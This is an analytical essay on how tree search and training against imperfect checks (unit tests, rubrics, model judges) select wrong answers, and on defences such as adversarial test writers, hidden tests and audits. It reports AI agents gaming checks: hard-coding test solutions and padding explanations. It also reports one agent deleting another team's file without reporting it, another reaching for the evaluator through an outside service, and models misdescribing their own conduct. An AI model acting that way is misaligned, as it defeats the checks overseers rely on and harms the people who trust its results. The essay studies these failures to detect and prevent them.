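Of these experiments, only the VinePPO one compares a learned scorer with checked completions using equal computation, and it concerns training. Snell and colleagues matched the number of samples, and Ugadiarov and colleagues used similar numbers of tokens, but learned scorers guided every search they compared. None of these studies compares tree search using a value network with the same search using checked completions, given equal computation. Most also used language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems.

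Game24 would suit such a test because a few lines of arithmetic can check any finished answer. In the experiments with ReSCALE, 32 complete solutions took about 2,500 tokens, so a budget of 5,000 tokens would allow about 64, enough for eight completions from each of eight possible first steps. A search with completions would also have to beat the much simpler method of generating separate solutions and stopping at the first one that passes the check.

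## Outcome checks that can be passed without doing the task

Simple arithmetic can show whether a Game24 answer is correct, because the whole task is to make 24 from the four numbers. In studies of games, the recorded result can also serve as the true objective. Most other tasks have only an indirect check. Even if a planner scores every plan by its real result on that check, it may choose plans that pass the check but fail the intended task.

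### How closely a check matches the task

The table runs roughly from the closest match to the loosest.

| Check | What it confirms | How a failure can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of a game | Who won | It can't, if winning is the objective |
| Formal proof checker | The proof establishes the statement as written | The statement doesn't say what its author meant |
| Unit tests | The program gives the right output on the tested inputs | The program fails on other inputs |
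| Rubric | The answer meets a list of criteria | The list omits something important, or the grader misapplies it |
| Model judge | A language model approves of the answer | The answer misleads the model |

A formal proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a precise logical language. An invalid proof almost never passes, but the checker can't verify that the statement being proved is what its author intended. Suppose a developer wants a sorting program with a proof that it works, and states the requirement as "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this requirement, because the developer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Someone has to notice the omission by reading the statement, which is at least much shorter than most proofs.

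Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Rajan (2026) that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software repairs, accept an incorrect repair. The paper still describes the checks used in mathematics and code as exact, which is too generous for code. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that modern agents often hard-code solutions to the tests that check their work.

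### Programs that pass only the visible tests

*AdverMCTS* (Li, Liu et al., 2026, presented at ICML) measured how much weak tests harm a tree search. It used 300 competition programming problems from each of two collections, APPS and TACO. Each node in the tree was a step of reasoning about the problem. From each new node, a language model with 4 billion parameters wrote a complete program. The search ran the program on at most five visible tests and propagated the share it passed back up the tree. The search used no value network, so every score came from running a finished program.

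A problem counted as solved if the chosen program passed all the hidden tests. The search solved 43.4% of the APPS problems and 31.0% of the TACO problems. When Li and colleagues let the same search use all the hidden tests, it solved 55.3% and 43.7%.

They conclude that the ordinary search often wrote a correct program but failed to pick it. That is probably the main reason for the gap, but the extra tests also guided the search as it ran, so some of the gain may come from exploring better ideas. The hidden tests may also accept some wrong programs, which this comparison can't detect.

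### Why rollouts give no protection

Suppose 0.1% of the programs a language model writes for a hard problem are correct, and another 1% are wrong but pass the visible tests. A planner writes programs until one passes or its budget runs out.

| Programs allowed | Nothing passes | Accepted error | Correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.5% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 33.1% | 60.8% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | about 0% | 90.9% | 9.1% |

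More search finds more correct programs here, but it finds ten times as many incorrect programs that pass the check. Rollouts can't distinguish the two because they measure how often programs pass, and both kinds do.

A tree search can even make correct programs rarer. Suppose it compares two first steps. If it starts by working out a general method, 5% of completed programs pass, all of them correct. If it starts by treating the visible inputs as special cases, 90% pass but none are correct. With one rollout from each step and ties broken at random, the search chooses the general method 7.5% of the time. With ten rollouts from each, it almost never does. More search therefore raises the measured score while lowering the true success rate, which is over-optimisation without a learned evaluator.

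The rollout averages, 0.05 and 0.9, are accurate estimates of the chance of passing, so fresh rollouts of the winning plan would give 0.9 again. The guarantee that a lone planner's rollouts never overrate a plan doesn't apply, because it assumes that the final reward is the real objective.

### An attacker that writes new tests

Li and colleagues' remedy is a second tree search, the attacker, which looks for tests that expose wrong programs. It works as follows:

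1. The main search keeps a pool of programs that have passed every test so far.
2. The attacker's tree explores testing strategies, such as trying an empty input or a very large number. For each new strategy, a language model reads the programs in the pool and writes several test inputs.
3. The system runs the programs on these inputs and rewards the attacker when their outputs differ, since at least one of them must then be wrong.
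4. The language model, acting as an arbiter, reads the problem and decides which output is correct, or discards the test as invalid.
5. New programs must pass the added test to enter the pool. The main search also lowers the value of the reasoning steps that led to programs that failed it.

At the end, the system ranks programs by the visible tests and breaks ties with the added ones. The table gives the share of problems solved, with the same number of rollouts in the main search.

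| Language model | Problems | Visible tests only | With the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | APPS | 43.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3, 4B | TACO | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | APPS | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | TACO | 21.7% | 28.0% |

For the 4B model, the attacker produced slightly more than half the gain that the search got from access to all the hidden tests. The attacker uses extra computation, but the full system with 16 rollouts beat the ordinary search with 32 rollouts while using fewer tokens.

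In a separate test on programs that had passed the visible tests, the attacker's tests caught 165 of 291 wrong ones, a recall of 56.7%. They also rejected 16.1% of the correct programs, or about 44 of 273, inferred from the reported precision of 78.95%. Filtering with these tests is therefore useful but far from reliable, since it reduced the share of wrong programs only from about 52% to 35%.

The arbiter accounts for some of the remaining errors. When Li and colleagues checked its labelled tests against correct programs on TACO, about 80% were valid. When the programs voted on the right output instead, only 38% were valid, because most of the programs often shared the same mistake. The attacker also earns no reward for a test if every program in the pool gives the same wrong answer, because their outputs don't differ.

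Raising the attacker's search budget from one rollout per round to two increased the success rate on the hardest APPS problems from 31% to 36%, but larger budgets brought little benefit or made results worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the attacker starts to over-optimise for disagreement, producing borderline inputs that make programs differ without revealing which is right. In that case, the defence has reintroduced a learned evaluator, the arbiter, and a search that can exploit its errors.

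### Training against a flawed check

Several studies from 2026 measured the effects of training a model against a flawed check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes answers, an automatic check accepts some of them, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how accepted errors spread. Let $p$ be the share of answers that pass the check, and $q$ the share of passing answers that are accepted errors. If the check never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is

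$$p\,(1-q)$$

Training optimizes only $p$, the fraction of answers that pass the check. If $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while $q$, the fraction of passing answers that are wrong, rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward improves but correct answers fall from 30% to 28%. In small simulated problems, the result depended on the starting value of $q$. When $q$ started at 0.1, correctness improved along with the reward. When it started at 0.3, correctness improved and then declined, and when it started at 0.5, correctness declined throughout.

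Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so copying the hint would pass. After 20 rounds of training, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. The researchers had made this shortcut easy to find and included it in the model's earlier training examples, so these figures show how large the gap between acceptance and correctness can be, but not its usual size.

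They also prove that nobody can detect wrong answers that the check accepted from the training record alone. The record contains the check's verdicts, which would be the same if every accepted answer were correct. A monitor that uses only this record therefore raises the alarm equally often whether or not there are errors. A person who understands the task and reads the answers can do better, but only by using information from outside the record.

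### Optimistic checks and an exact score

Arunkumar and colleagues built a task in which they could compute the true score of every answer. A program allows or blocks a request according to a list of access rules, and a language model explains the decision by citing some of the request's ten features. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so another program can work out which features determined each decision. The true score rewards an explanation for citing those features and no others.

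They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the exact score and on several flawed versions of it. Before training, they measured each check's selection error, the chance that it scores the worse of two explanations higher. All the runs in the table started from an exact score of 0.731.

| Check used in training | Selection error | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
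| Are the cited features enough to settle the decision? | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Is the stated decision right? | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Exact score for rules with one missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875 and 0.840 |

The second check tends to score explanations above their true value. It ignores irrelevant features, so the model learnt to pad its explanations. In one run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the run that ended at 0.667, the check gave a score of 0.940. The check with a missing rule underrated many explanations but mostly ranked them correctly, so it did no clear harm.

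Using a language model to judge which features an explanation cited was also harmless in the one run that did so, which ended with an exact score of 0.865. A model judge with a narrow task can therefore be safer than a programmed check that measures the wrong thing.

In ten further runs with different software and models, training on the check that encouraged padding always gave a lower exact score than training on the exact score itself, so the direction of the effect is well supported. Its size is uncertain, because the gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiments, and Arunkumar and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

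### Rubrics and a judge that code overwhelmed

A rubric breaks a vague objective into criteria, such as mentioning a drug's side effects. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Either a weak or a strong language model graded its answers against the rubrics, and a panel of three leading models then regraded them.

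At regular points in training, the researchers counted the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met but all three panel members had rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no rising trend | 19–28%, no rising trend |

The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. A stronger grader made far fewer of these mistakes but couldn't fix the rubrics. After the model's medical training with the strong grader, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

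About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. The trained model's answers became more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. The panel is also made up of language models, so it may share some of the graders' errors, but that wouldn't explain why the same models reversed their preference when the rubrics were removed.

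A model judge can also accept answers that no person would. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated phone on which agents search messages, book rides and do similar tasks. A check compares an agent's actions with a reference solution, using exact rules for items such as email addresses and a language model for free text. When the researchers used an early version of this check as a training reward, an agent learnt to fill its final message with increasingly complex code. The message contained no meaningful information, but the code overwhelmed the judge, which accepted it. Adding a check on the message's style stopped this.

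People labelled 450 runs as successes or failures. Of the runs the improved check accepted, 99% were real successes, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model judging whole runs by itself. The runs came from ordinary agents attempting the tasks, so the 99% figure may not hold for an agent trained against the check.

### What carries over to planning

All four studies concern training, which changes the model and can make an occasional error more frequent if the check accepts it. A planner that uses a fixed model only chooses among answers the model already produces, and it carries nothing over from one task to the next. A correctness rate of 2.2% after training therefore doesn't predict how the same check would affect a planner.

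The check's own errors do carry over to the planner's choices. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that selection error also drives the choice in best-of-$N$ sampling. If a model sometimes writes padded explanations, a planner using their optimistic check will tend to pick them. The check that scores only the decision gives nearly every candidate full marks, so the planner chooses among the explanations almost at random.

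Planners also often use models already trained on such checks. In the digit task, about 98% of the answers that passed after training were wrong. A planner that sampled from that model and used the same check would be choosing almost entirely among wrong answers that had passed, however many rollouts it ran.

### Cheating by released agents

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often released agents cheat. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

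Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs. Gray Swan warns in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that even small rates matter because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent cheated at 0.8% of its opportunities, independently each time, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

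Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on it, at 11%, and the next lowest was 39%. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found rates between 7.8% and 14.1% for five models in cybersecurity tasks. More capable models weren't clearly more likely to cheat, and the institute thinks training methods have a large influence.

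None of these tests isolates the effect of search. The models differ in their training and in many other ways, and the published rates don't cover the same model at several search budgets. Cheating and accepted errors also only partly overlap, since some attempts to cheat fail and a program can pass weak tests by accident. The results do show that released agents cheat without being asked to, so a planner built on them could find and select that behaviour.

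In one incident at the institute, a configuration mistake left a task with no solution, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation system. This is an extreme case of the earlier calculation. When no correct solution exists, only a wrong answer that the check accepts can pass, and more search can't find anything better.

### Hidden tests and audits

Developers can keep some tests hidden from the planner and use them once, on its final choice. In the earlier example with 1,000 programs, suppose the hidden tests reject 90% of the wrong programs that pass the visible tests. The planner still returns a wrong program 90.9% of the time, but a wrong program passes the hidden tests in only about 9% of all runs.

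If the planner may instead keep searching until a program also passes the hidden tests, it ends up with a correct program half the time and one with an undetected error the other half. Success is much higher than before, but so is the rate of undetected errors, because the planner now searches against the hidden tests too.

Hidden tests work best when the visible tests cover too few inputs, and help less when both omit the same thing. For example, if rubric writers rarely penalise long-windedness, hiding some of their criteria won't reveal that the answers have become too long.

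In an audit, someone judges accepted results by the real objective. Moya and colleagues used audits to steer training away from accepted errors that auditors had found. When they audited all accepted answers, 97.2% of test answers were correct, and when they audited a quarter, 95.2% were. Their audits were always right because the task had known answers. Mistaken audits would weaken the correction, and their formal guarantee also requires audits that cover the errors the model makes.

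Auditors should sample from the plans a planner selects rather than from everything the model writes, because search changes which errors are common. If 100 randomly chosen selected plans contain no errors, auditors can be about 95% confident that the error rate among selected plans is below 3%. They would need to repeat the audit after any increase in the search budget, because the first result is weak evidence about the plans a larger search will select.

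These errors are hard to find in practice. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, describes inspecting runs with suspiciously high scores. This doesn't work on tasks scored only as pass or fail, because a successful cheat gets the same score as a real success. On those tasks METR used another language model to look for cheating, and both methods produced many false alarms. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm each case that its software flagged, but warns that the software may have missed others. Asking the agent is also unreliable, because the models in the UK institute's tests described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases.
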